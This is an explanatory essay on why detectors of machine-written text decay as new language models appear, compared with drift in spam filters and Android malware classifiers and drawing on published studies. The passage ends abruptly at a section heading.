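# Why machine-text detectors decay over time, and what research on spam and malware drift predicts

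## What do machine-text detectors do, and what does it mean for one to decay?

A machine-text detector is a classifier that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote or rewrote a text. Teachers use detectors on essays, websites use them on reviews and comments, and journals use them on manuscripts. NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, ran every submission to one of its 2026 tracks through a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review, as Nakajima and Mizuno report in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026). The detector was Pangram, whose monthly users grew from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later, according to the technology news site The Decoder (2026).

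A text's generator is the language model that produced it. Each released version counts as its own generator, because two versions from the same company can write quite differently. A detector decays when its errors increase over time while its weights stay the same and the texts people submit to it change. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-4 and did not update it. It caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward.

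### How a detector arrives at a score

Most detectors in wide use are supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. The makers first collect text that people certainly wrote, which in practice means text from before chatbots spread. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a pool of about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021. If the makers paired human film reviews with machine essays on chemistry, the classifier could do well just by learning topics. So they use mirror text, which they make by having a model rewrite a known human text. Nakajima and Mizuno, for instance, had each generator reduce a scientific abstract to its key points and then expand those points into a new abstract. The original and its mirror share their content, so they differ mainly in wording. Training then adjusts a neural network until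 it gives mirrors high scores and originals low ones.

Emi and Spero found that this recipe stops improving the classifier early, because most examples are easy and a network learns little from those it already gets right. They address this with hard negative mining. They run the partly trained classifier over the large pool of human documents, pick out the ones it wrongly flags as machine-written, have language models mirror them, and add both versions to the training set.

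Trained detectors do very well on texts that resemble their training texts. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a small classifier for each of 23 generators, and the median classifier caught 99.9% of its own generator's rewrites while flagging 1% of human abstracts. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) point out in *Hitting a Moving Target* that many different boundaries can perfectly separate the human and machine texts in a training set, but only some of them would also separate human text from machine text of a new kind. The training set contains no information about which boundaries those are.

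Zero-shot detectors need no labelled examples and use a language model's word probabilities. The model reads a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model, and is calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the model gave each token in a passage a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Generators mostly choose high-probability tokens, so machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text.

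Raw perplexity misleads when the words are predictable whoever wrote them. Emi and Spero note that perplexity methods fail on human documents that the language model met in training, such as the Declaration of Independence. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, adjust for how predictable each context is. At every position in the passage, their method draws alternative tokens from the model's probabilities for that position, keeping the preceding words as they stand. It compares the log-probability of the real passage, log p(x), with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the log-probabilities of the alternatives:

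d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −200, and the alternatives average −230 with a standard deviation of 10. Then d is 3, so the passage's words were much more probable than the model's own random draws. A passage at −229 would score 0.1. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine passages typically scored around 3 and human passages close to 0. Binoculars, another well-known zero-shot detector, compares the probabilities from two related language models.

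These methods have no training set to go out of date, but they assume that the model computing the probabilities resembles the unknown generator, and that assumption can also become less accurate over time. *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a University of Waterloo thesis that tested Binoculars on several generations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, found that zero-shot detection fails on the newer ones. Nakajima and Mizuno tested four public detectors without further training, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, and each missed more than two-thirds of every generator's rewrites.

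A much simpler method, asking a strong general-purpose model who wrote a text, has recently caught up. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. Across 61 models, accuracy closely tracked general capability, so users can get a better detector by switching to each new model, without collecting any training data. It is too early to know how well a fixed model of this kind stays accurate over time. Carbon flagged 0.5% of the news articles published after its release that Pangram had judged human, but some of the flagged articles may have come from newer generators.

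All of these detectors work from the text alone. Watermarking, by contrast, requires the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, because the generator has to put a statistical signal into its word choices that a matching test can find later.

### From scores to errors

A detector flags a text when the text's score reaches a threshold. The detection rate is the share of machine texts it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The threshold in use is called the operating point, and operators usually choose it to hold the false positive rate at a set value, such as 1%.

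Detector scores should not be read as probabilities, although they look like them. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that with a threshold of 0.5 on RAID, a shared benchmark for detectors, Fast-DetectGPT flags 23.2% of human texts, LLMDet flags 96.0%, and Binoculars flags none. The operator has to find the right threshold by experiment. Nakajima and Mizuno ran each of their detectors on thousands of human abstracts that were not in its training data, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores, so that 1% of those abstracts scored above it.

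That 1% holds only for human text similar to the text used to set it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives a stark example.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used an open detector from Pangram, at a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark texts. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only web pages in the study's control set and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. These false positive rates are somewhat too high, because any machine text already on the control pages counts as a false positive, but the gap between the two kinds of page is large.

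Researchers often summarize a detector's performance in a single number that doesn't depend on a threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless at a threshold strict enough to flag very few human texts, as an invented example with 1,000 human and 1,000 machine texts shows.

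| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 (1%) | 20 (2%) |
| 0.80 | 100 (10%) | 700 (70%) |
| 0.50 | 300 (30%) | 950 (95%) |

If the scores spread evenly between these thresholds, the AUROC is a respectable 0.88, but the detector catches only 20 of 1,000 machine texts at a 1% false positive rate. This is because ten unusual human texts have very high scores. They are 1% of the human sample, so they can lower the AUROC by at most 0.01, but they determine the threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

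A detector's AUROC can fall modestly while its detection rate at a low false positive rate falls much further. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts and had four small open-weight models either write on the same topics or rewrite the human texts. On the directly written texts, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.990 and a detection rate of 91.2% at a 1% false positive rate. On the rewritten texts, its AUROC was still 0.874, but its detection rate was 30.8%. Decay is therefore best measured as a change in the false positive and false negative rates at a fixed operating point.

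### What drifts

Statisticians and machine learning researchers have a general name for the cause of decay. Concept drift is change over time in the data that a classifier meets, so that what it learned in training no longer fits. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, defines it as a difference, between any two points in time, in the source that generates the data. Random noise does not count, because the source behind it stays the same. A later review with the same title, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), writes the definition in terms of a joint probability. Let x be a text and y its label, human or machine. Drift has occurred if, for some time t,

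P_t(x, y) ≠ P_{t+1}(x, y)

The joint probability is P(x) × P(y|x), so drift can come from a change in the inputs, P(x), or in the relation between a text and its label, P(y|x). Žliobaitė also lists a change in the class shares, P(y), here the proportion of text that is machine-written.

A new generator changes P(x) because it favours different words from its predecessors, so texts that were rare become common. Nakajima and Mizuno compared the word frequencies of their 23 generators in pairs and found that the more two generators' vocabularies differed, the worse a detector trained on one performed on the other.

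The shares of human and machine text have changed a lot since late 2022. Nakajima and Mizuno cite an estimate that models were used in at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and *NormDetect* (2026) cites one that about 35% of new websites published by mid-2025 were machine-generated or machine-assisted. A change in shares alone doesn't affect a detector's detection rate or false positive rate, but it changes the fraction of flags that are correct.

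P(y|x) changes when the correct label for the same text changes, which can happen with machine text. Geng and Poibeau (2025) argue in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that there is no consistent definition of what detectors look for. Some benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used label human text as machine-written if a model has edited it at all, and the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. If a university switched from one rule to the other, the correct label for many essays would change even though their text had not. Changes in how people write can have a similar effect. If people pick up phrases from chatbots, a phrase that once suggested that a model wrote the text could come from either a person or a model.

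By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) depends on the class shares and on what the text in each class looks like, so a new generator usually changes all three at once. Some researchers call only changes in P(y|x) "real drift" and call changes in what each class looks like "virtual", but Žliobaitė argues that the distinction matters little in practice.

Žliobaitė distinguishes sudden drift, in which one source replaces another at once, from gradual drift, in which both are active for a while and the new one slowly takes over. A model release is sudden, but the drift it causes for a detector is mostly gradual, because people keep using older models and those models' texts stay in circulation.

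### Who causes the drift, and which error follows

Ren and colleagues name three changes that continue after a detector goes into service: companies release new generators, people rewrite machine text to get it past detectors, and human writing changes. The detection rate is measured only on machine texts, and the false positive rate only on human texts. A new generator can therefore cause a frozen detector, one that its makers trained once and never updated, to miss machine text, but it cannot make the detector flag more human writing. The same is true of a humanizer, a tool or prompt that rewrites machine text so that detectors take it for human writing.

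Changes in human writing cause the opposite error. As human writing moves away from the older text used to set the threshold, some of it crosses the threshold and the detector wrongly flags it as machine-written. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, changes in human writing produced false positives, while the other two changes mainly reduced detection. An operator who notices can raise the threshold until the false positive rate is back at 1%, but this also lowers the detection rate.

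Vendors have to deal with all of this at once. The model card for version 3.3 of Pangram's detector, released in May (Pangram, 2026), lists better detection of the latest models and of humanized text, and fewer false positives on writing by non-native English speakers.

New models and changing habits cause natural drift. Humanizing, or changing a text so that it passes the detector, causes adversarial drift. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three features of adversarial drift. It changes only the class that the classifier is trying to catch, it depends on the classifier in use because the other side learns about that classifier first, and its purpose is always to defeat that classifier. Natural drift would happen without any detector and may leave the detector unharmed, whereas adversarial drift is aimed at the detector's weaknesses. Ren and colleagues describe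 this as a disadvantage of timing. The detector "moves first" because its makers publish it and leave it fixed until the next update, while a user can keep editing and resubmitting a text until it passes.

It can be hard to tell from a particular text whether someone was trying to evade detection. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on passages that leading models had written after reading five samples of an author's work. The detectors missed between 10% and 18% of these passages, compared with 1% or less when the prompt simply asked for a piece on some topic. Someone might ask for an author's style to fool a detector or because they like the style. The detector makes the same error either way, but only the person who wants to evade it will try again after being caught.

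Spam filters and malware detectors are the natural comparison because they are also classifiers whose inputs change over time. A spam filter separates wanted from unwanted email, and a malware detector separates harmless from harmful programs. The harmless class changes as people write about new things and developers build new software, while spammers and malware authors rework their output to avoid detection. False alarms are serious in both cases, so operators keep the false positive rate low and accept some misses. Spammers nearly always want to get past the filter, whereas many people who write with a language model aren't thinking about detectors, so evasion accounts for a smaller share of the drift in text. Security researchers have watched their classifiers age for more than twenty years and have developed ways to measure it, such as Area Under Time (AUT), which averages a classifier's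 performance over successive periods after training.

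## How did spam and malware filters age?

In the early 2000s most researchers treated spam filtering as a fixed classification task. They trained a classifier on part of a collection of spam and wanted mail, then tested it on the rest. Fawcett (2004) argued in *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* that this left out the hard part, because the mail reaching a real account keeps changing.

### Spam

Fawcett examined the spam that Paul Wouters of Xtended Internet received in 2002. He looked for weeks in which a word exceeded its average weekly count by far more than chance would explain. Some words, such as "free" and "click", came and went all year. "Nigeria", "Lagos" and "beneficiary" burst together in week 18, when a wave of emails asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account. "Christmas" burst late in the year and presumably does so every year. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware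 Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) lists such recurring drift as a separate type, alongside sudden and gradual drift.

A word's value as evidence of spam rises and falls. Before the Nigerian scam, "Nigeria" was a weak sign of spam. In April 2003 spammers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon afterwards most of the words specific to that campaign were of little use for predicting spam.

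The proportion of spam also changed. Fawcett combined Wouters's spam with legitimate mail he had saved himself, and estimated that spam made up 67% to 99% of messages, depending on the week. This estimate is rough because the two streams belonged to different people, but in another user's mail the proportion ranged from 32% to 90% by day within a single month. If a filter catches 90% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail, about 2.3% of the messages it flags are legitimate on the 32% day and about 0.1% on the 90% day, even though the filter has not changed.

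Spammers also changed their messages to get past filters. When mail programs began to block stock subject lines and then phrases such as "viagra" in the body, spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible HTML comments inside words. People could still read the text, but simple phrase matching failed. Some filters then stripped out the stray punctuation and counted it as further evidence of spam. Spammers also padded their messages with ordinary English words to mislead statistical filters.

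Fawcett documented the changes in spam but didn't measure how much they hurt a filter. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, 2010) measured this by running old and new versions of a filter on old and new spam. The filter was SpamAssassin, an open-source program with hundreds of rules, each of which looks for one spamming trick. Every rule that matches adds points, and a message with enough points counts as spam. The team ran six releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that decoy addresses had collected between 1998 and 2010, then grouped the messages by which releases caught them. The table gives the share of each group that each release caught.

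| Group of spam | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably undisguised ("Viagra", "pill") | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Most common from about 2004 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Growing from 2007 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly from before 2002 | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

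Weighted by group size, the 2002 release caught about 30% of the archive and the 2009 release about 87%. The old filters missed almost all of the spam that became most common around 2004, and no release caught it reliably until January 2007. The old filters did much better on undisguised spam, which never went away. The last row shows a group that was common before 2002. The 2002 release caught 17% of it, but the 2009 release caught none. Guerra and colleagues think that an even earlier release had dealt with these messages, and that the developers stopped maintaining rules for them once the messages became rare. Each new release did drop many rules. The 2009 release removed 253 and added 92.

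These percentages understate how well SpamAssassin worked in practice, because the team had to switch off the checks against outside blacklists. The archive also contains only spam, so the study gives no false positive rates.

Some spam tricks became rarer after SpamAssassin began to look for them, but others did not. Invalid dates fell from 23% of spam before the 2002 release to 4% afterwards, and subject lines in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5% and became less common only after 2008. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers kept using old bulk-mail software, or still believed that the old tricks worked. It is hard to say how much of each decline the filter caused. Disguises based on HTML, for instance, began to decline at the end of 2003, some months before the release that first looked for them.

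Spam also changed less than the arms-race picture suggests. Guerra and colleagues cite an analysis by Sullivan, who scored 2,500 spam messages on SpamAssassin's rules and found that a component that was stable over time captured 70% of the information, while a changing component captured 16%. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly. This is compatible with an arms race if most spam barely changes and a minority changes quickly.

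Research on text messages gives a more recent but less clean measurement. In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of classifier on spam dating up to 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021, and tested each version on later messages. The 2012 version caught 99% of the spam held out from its own collection. On samples from the first quarter of each year from 2018 to 2023, it caught between 60% and 83%, with the lowest rate in 2020 and the highest in 2021. The 2018 version still caught 98% in early 2023.

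The 2012 filter's lower scores on later spam don't show that it aged faster than the 2018 one, because the two were trained on different kinds of messages. The 2012 collection has only 747 spam messages, all in English, whereas the later spam came from Twitter and Weibo posts in dozens of languages. The older filters were therefore tested on a new source and new languages as well as newer spam. The newer filters' near-perfect scores are also hard to interpret, because their training data included spam from social media but no harmless messages from there. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on all their data and tested it on a set that included ordinary tweets, it flagged 71% of the harmless messages. The newer filters may catch nearly all later spam partly because they flag nearly everything that looks like a social media post.

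### Android malware

Malware researchers have larger collections with dates attached. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) contains just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. The labels come from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. The team labeled an app harmless if no engine flagged it and malware if at least four did, and discarded the rest. They described each app by 4,561 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls.

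The team trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held back the last month of each year as a same-period test. Apps from 2016–17 served as the near-future test and apps from 2018–25 as the far-future test. The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct, here on a scale of 0 to 100. These are the results for LightGBM, a classifier built from many decision trees, which had the best F1 on the first two tests and nearly the best on the third:

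| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same period (2013–14) | 97.5 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| Near future (2016–17) | 59.5 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.741 |
| Far future (2018–25) | 47.2 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.780 |

The decline came entirely from missed malware, and false alarms became slightly rarer. AUROC rose between the near and far tests, although the detection rate at the operating point kept falling.

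F1 moved less steadily than the averages suggest, dropping sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovering in 2019–22 and dropping sharply again between 2023 and 2024. The last drop is partly an artefact of how little malware the collection has from 2024, only 794 pieces among more than 48,000 apps. A classifier that caught all of it and flagged 1.3% of the harmless apps would still have an F1 of only about 72. For 2025, with 23 pieces of malware, the same classifier would have an F1 of about 7. The earlier drop and recovery are much firmer evidence because those years have at least 21,000 pieces of malware each.

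A classifier that looks at an app in several ways might age more slowly, because a change that hides malware from one view could leave it visible in another. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 858,859 apps, describing each by its code and permissions, its behaviour in a sandbox, and the pattern of calls between its functions. The training data contained only apps from 2013. With LightGBM, the best single view had an F1 of 40.3 on apps from 2016–17, and the best combination had 39.7. On apps from 2018–25 the combination did better, at 47.9 against 35.7.

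So combining views helped this classifier in the long run, but did nothing to prevent the first large drop from above 90. The gain is also somewhat inflated, because the team reported the best way of combining the views for each classifier and test. One neural network did worse on the far-future apps with combined views than with sandbox behaviour alone. Classifiers trained on each view separately agreed well in 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than expected by chance.

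Kamol and colleagues found that the harmless apps changed too, and that their call patterns changed more than the malware's did. Yet false alarms stayed low in LAMDA. A class can change a great deal without crossing the classifier's boundary. Text detectors may be more prone to false alarms, since changes in human writing did cause them in Ren and colleagues' experiments.

### Why some drops are sudden

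Malware researchers sort samples into families, groups that share code and behaviour, much as texts from one generator share habits of wording. A classifier's overall detection rate D is an average over families, where w is a family's share of current malware and d is the classifier's detection rate on that family:

D = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

Drift can lower the overall detection rate, D, in three ways. A new family can appear with a low detection rate, d, an old family can change so that its d falls, or families that the classifier already detected poorly can grow as a share of the total. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of every family it knows. If a new family takes 30% of the total and the classifier catches only 10% of it, D falls to 69.5%. If that family later shrinks to 5% of the total, D rises to about 91% without any update to the classifier. If instead an existing family with a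 30% share changes so that the classifier catches 85% of it, D falls only to 92%.

New malware families can start with a very low d because the classifier has no examples of them. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) describes the worst case, in which a new family looks exactly like harmless software in the features the classifier uses. Its d is low from the first day, and D falls as fast as the family spreads. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) report that new families can reduce accuracy to nearly random levels.

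An old family usually changes less, because its developers still want it to do the same job. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, compared two versions of Airpush, a family that pushes advertisements to phones. The 2014 version used a timer to show a notification every 24 hours. After Android 8.0 restricted background activity, a later version instead waited for system events and kept the phone awake. Both versions fetched advertisements from a web address and showed them from the background, and they shared many of the features a classifier would see. *FARM* (2026) still identified the right family for 81.4% of later variants of families it knew. Because that test measured family identification rather than malware detection, it only loosely supports the contrast with new families.

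Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, traced drops in performance to particular malware families. They trained a classifier on the first six months of a collection from 2014–18 and tested it on every later month. For each month they also trained a comparison classifier that had seen half of that month's apps. When the comparison classifier did better, they checked which families it caught and the original missed. Two families, Airpush and Dnotua, explained most of the decline. Adding Dnotua samples from six later months to the training data improved detection a great deal. Giving the comparison classifier new harmless apps along with the new malware made almost no difference. The detailed analysis covers only one collection and its five largest families, so it doesn't show that two families usually explain most of a decline.

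Yearly counts in McNdroid show that the mix of malware families can change abruptly. Dnotua was 0.1% of the malware in 2016, 18% in 2017, 15% in 2018 and 1% in 2019. Dowgin made up 32% of the malware in 2014, so it was well represented in early training data, but it had almost vanished by 2017. These dates fit the drop and recovery in LAMDA, which draws on the same app repository, though Haque and colleagues did not test whether these families caused them. Dnotua also shows that a new family can be hard to distinguish from a shift in the mix. It existed in 2013, but with only two samples in the collection, it was effectively new.

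A new malware family can make a classifier less accurate without introducing new features. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues retrained two versions of an Android malware classifier every month from 2015 to 2021. One version could add newly invented features each time, while the other kept the feature list from the first three months of 2015. The two performed about equally well, but a classifier that the team never retrained declined. Retraining helped because it kept the classifier up to date with new combinations of old features. A new language model causes a similar change when it uses familiar words in different proportions.

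### Predictions for text detectors

If generators behave like malware families, text detectors should age much as malware detectors did. Text researchers can check this more easily than malware researchers could, because companies announce when they release their models.

Tests that mix dates should overstate how well a detector will work. If a tester shuffles texts from old and new generators before splitting them into training and test sets, the detector has already seen text from every generator in the test set. Malware research had the same problem, and *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that high published scores can make malware classification look like a solved problem. A detector trained only on generators released before some date, and tested only on later ones, should therefore have a clearly lower detection rate than the same detector tested on a mixture, at the same false positive rate.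 This prediction is false if the two detection rates are about equal for several cut-off dates.

Decay should also be uneven. A frozen detector's monthly detection rate should drop when an unfamiliar generator becomes popular, change little when a company makes a small update to a familiar one, and sometimes recover when the unfamiliar generator falls out of use. A few generators should account for most of the misses. The prediction is false if detection declines by about the same amount each month regardless of which models people use, or if each generator's share of the misses roughly matches its share of use.

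When SpamAssassin's developers improved it on current spam, it stopped catching some spam from before 2002. A machine-text detector retrained mostly on the latest generators should likewise lose some accuracy on older ones that are still in use. This prediction is false if updated detectors match or beat their predecessors on every older generator without flagging more human texts. Guerra and colleagues suggested running old and new filters together to catch both kinds of spam, but a text detector built that way would also produce the false positives of each version.

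## What happens to a detector when a new language model is released?

If text detectors age as malware detectors do, a detector trained on older generators should lose much of its accuracy at a few releases and little at most others. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this in October 2026 on 23 model versions, taken in order of release from June 2023 to August 2026. Fourteen were from OpenAI, five from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Meta.

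Each version rewrote 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed. The published abstracts use plain characters such as straight quotation marks, while language models often produce curved quotation marks and long dashes. Nakajima and Mizuno converted every text to the same plain characters so that a detector could not learn to spot the typography alone. They trained small neural classifiers, each on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, and tested them on 791 other abstracts and their rewrites. The classifiers differed only in which models had written the training rewrites.

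### Four ways to maintain a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno compared four maintenance scenarios, which differ in the rewrites the detector has trained on before it judges a given version. All training rewrites come from the same company as that version, and the threshold always gives 1% false positives.

| Scenario | Training rewrites come from | Situation it represents | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
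| Current version | The version itself | The maker has full access to the model it is screening for | Median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | The version and all earlier ones | The maker retrains as soon as a new model appears | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | Earlier versions | Texts from a new model arrive before the maker has trained on any | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions |
| Frozen | The company's earliest version in the study | The maker never updates the detector | Depends on the company |

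Just after a release, a detector has usually been trained only on past versions. Of the 23 versions, 20 had a predecessor to train on. The detector worked fairly well on 18 of these, with a median detection rate of 95.4% and a minimum of 85.5%, for GPT-5.1. It missed most of the rewrites by the other two, catching 26.6% of those by GPT-5, the first model of its generation, and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the first model in Meta's Muse family whose weights anyone can download.

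The rewrites by these two models still differed detectably from human writing. A detector trained on GPT-5's own rewrites caught practically all of them, and one trained on Muse-Glimmer's caught 97.4%. The detector trained on older models' rewrites had not learned those differences. A major technical change does not always cause a collapse in detection. Meta rebuilt Llama 4 as a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and a detector trained on earlier Llama models still caught 99.2% of its rewrites.

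Nakajima and Mizuno varied the threshold, the classifier and the rewriting prompt to check whether the two collapses depended on any of them. The table gives the detection rate for detectors trained only on past versions.

| Variation | GPT-5 | Muse-Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| Threshold at 5% false positives | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Threshold at 0.5% false positives | 19.0% | 2.2% |
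| Classifier that uses only word frequencies | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Main prompt, 500 abstracts | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Prompt asking for academic language, 500 abstracts | 5.8% | 15.3% |
| Prompt asking for clarity and coherence, 500 abstracts | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The collapses appear in every row. The lighter prompts also made detection harder, even for detectors trained on the current version. Those detectors caught a median of 75.9% when the prompt asked only for more clarity and coherence, compared with 97.3% for the main prompt on the same number of abstracts.

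The frozen detectors show that a detector's age is a poor guide to its accuracy. The one trained on GPT-4, from June 2023, missed nearly everything from GPT-5 onward, a little over two years later. The one trained on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, which came out almost two years later, a loss of about a seventh of its detection rate.

### Older models can be missed too

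Nakajima and Mizuno also trained one detector for each of the 23 versions and tested each detector on all 23, which gave 529 combinations. How close together two models were released often mattered more than whether the same company made them. A detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Meta's Llama 3.3, which was released within weeks of that version. A detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, although both are OpenAI models.

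Detectors trained on newer models also often failed on older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI's latest in the study, caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among the 104 pairs of versions that the same company released on different dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's in 41. So new models are not simply harder to detect than old ones. The failures on older models fit the prediction from spam filters about detectors that train mostly on the latest models. Keeping older rewrites in the training set largely prevented these failures.

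### Vocabulary distance

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that vocabulary explains why a detector trained on one model works on some others and fails on the rest. For every version, they calculated each word's share of all the words in its rewrites. They then compared each pair of versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

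Let P and Q be the word shares of two models, and let M be their average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from M adds up, over all words, the share in P times the logarithm (to base 2) of the share in P divided by the share in M. The JSD averages that quantity for the two models:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

It is 0 if the two models use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common.

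Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "show" and "reveal". Model A uses "show" 90% of the time and "reveal" 10%, and model B does the opposite, so their average is 50% each. Model A's divergence from the average is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. Model B's is the same, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is the mean of the two, is also about 0.53. If model C uses "show" 80% of the time and "reveal" 20%, the JSD between A and C is only about 0.014. A detector that learned to treat "show" as a sign of machine writing would work on C and fail on B.

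Across the 253 pairs of versions, the JSD had a rank correlation of −0.85 with detection averaged over the two directions of each pair. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that detection was always worse for pairs with more different vocabularies. Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, the two versions that caused the collapses, differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors from the same company.

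The correlation does not prove that vocabulary caused the failures. A new generation of models usually differs from the last in many ways at once, including sentence length, the order of ideas and word choice. If these change together, vocabulary distance will correlate with failure even when the detector relies mainly on sentence structure. Nakajima and Mizuno adjusted for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites, and the correlation was still −0.80, but they did not adjust for sentence structure. With the two lighter prompts, the correlation weakened to −0.66 and −0.73.

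The classifier that uses only word frequencies offers some evidence that changes in vocabulary play a causal role. It has no information about word order, and it collapsed at the same two releases, so a change in vocabulary is enough to break a detector that relies on words. Showing the same for the neural detectors would take an experiment that changes a model's words but keeps its sentence structure.

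Ren and colleagues reached a comparable result with a different measure of similarity. They trained detectors on single sentences from rewritten abstracts and tested them across five models. The detectors nearly always caught more than 89% of sentences by the model they had trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 caught only 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Detectors transferred better among five Gemini models from Google.

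Ren and colleagues measured how alike two models were by converting each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes it, and training a simple classifier to tell the two models' sentences apart. The more mistakes this classifier made, the better a detector trained on one model worked on the other, with a correlation of 0.755. The five models gave only ten pairs to compare, and Ren and colleagues call the analysis suggestive. They used a threshold of 0.5 rather than a fixed false positive rate, so their detection rates are not directly comparable with Nakajima and Mizuno's.

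### A commercial detector across 23 models

Academic classifiers trained on a few thousand examples could be more fragile than a commercial product trained on millions. In September 2026 Nakajima and Mizuno therefore tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 400 abstracts rewritten by each of the 23 versions and on 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged one human abstract, a false positive rate of 0.02% (95% confidence interval up to 0.11%).

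Pangram's miss rate varied widely between models. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human, so a label of "AI-assisted" counted as a success. By this generous standard, Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. The rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Weighted by each field's number of abstracts, the overall miss rate comes to about 32%.

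New releases explain only some of these misses. Pangram released version 3.3.2 in May 2026, before five of the 23 models came out. Even if it had missed 79.8% of the rewrites by those five, it would still have to miss about 19% on average for the other 18 to reach the overall rate. Its miss rate also did not correlate significantly with a model's release date. Much of the error probably comes from the task, because these rewrites keep a person's findings and change only the wording. Pangram's threshold adds to the misses, because it is about fifty times stricter on human abstracts than the 1% that Nakajima and Mizuno set for their own detectors.

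Pangram withdrew version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, after launching version 4. Version 4.1 did very well in Desai and colleagues' tests and flagged none of the human documents. But they did not score it on human ideas in machine prose, the closest match to a rewritten abstract, so their result doesn't show whether the newer version closed the gap.

### GPT-5.4 and Pangram's own figures

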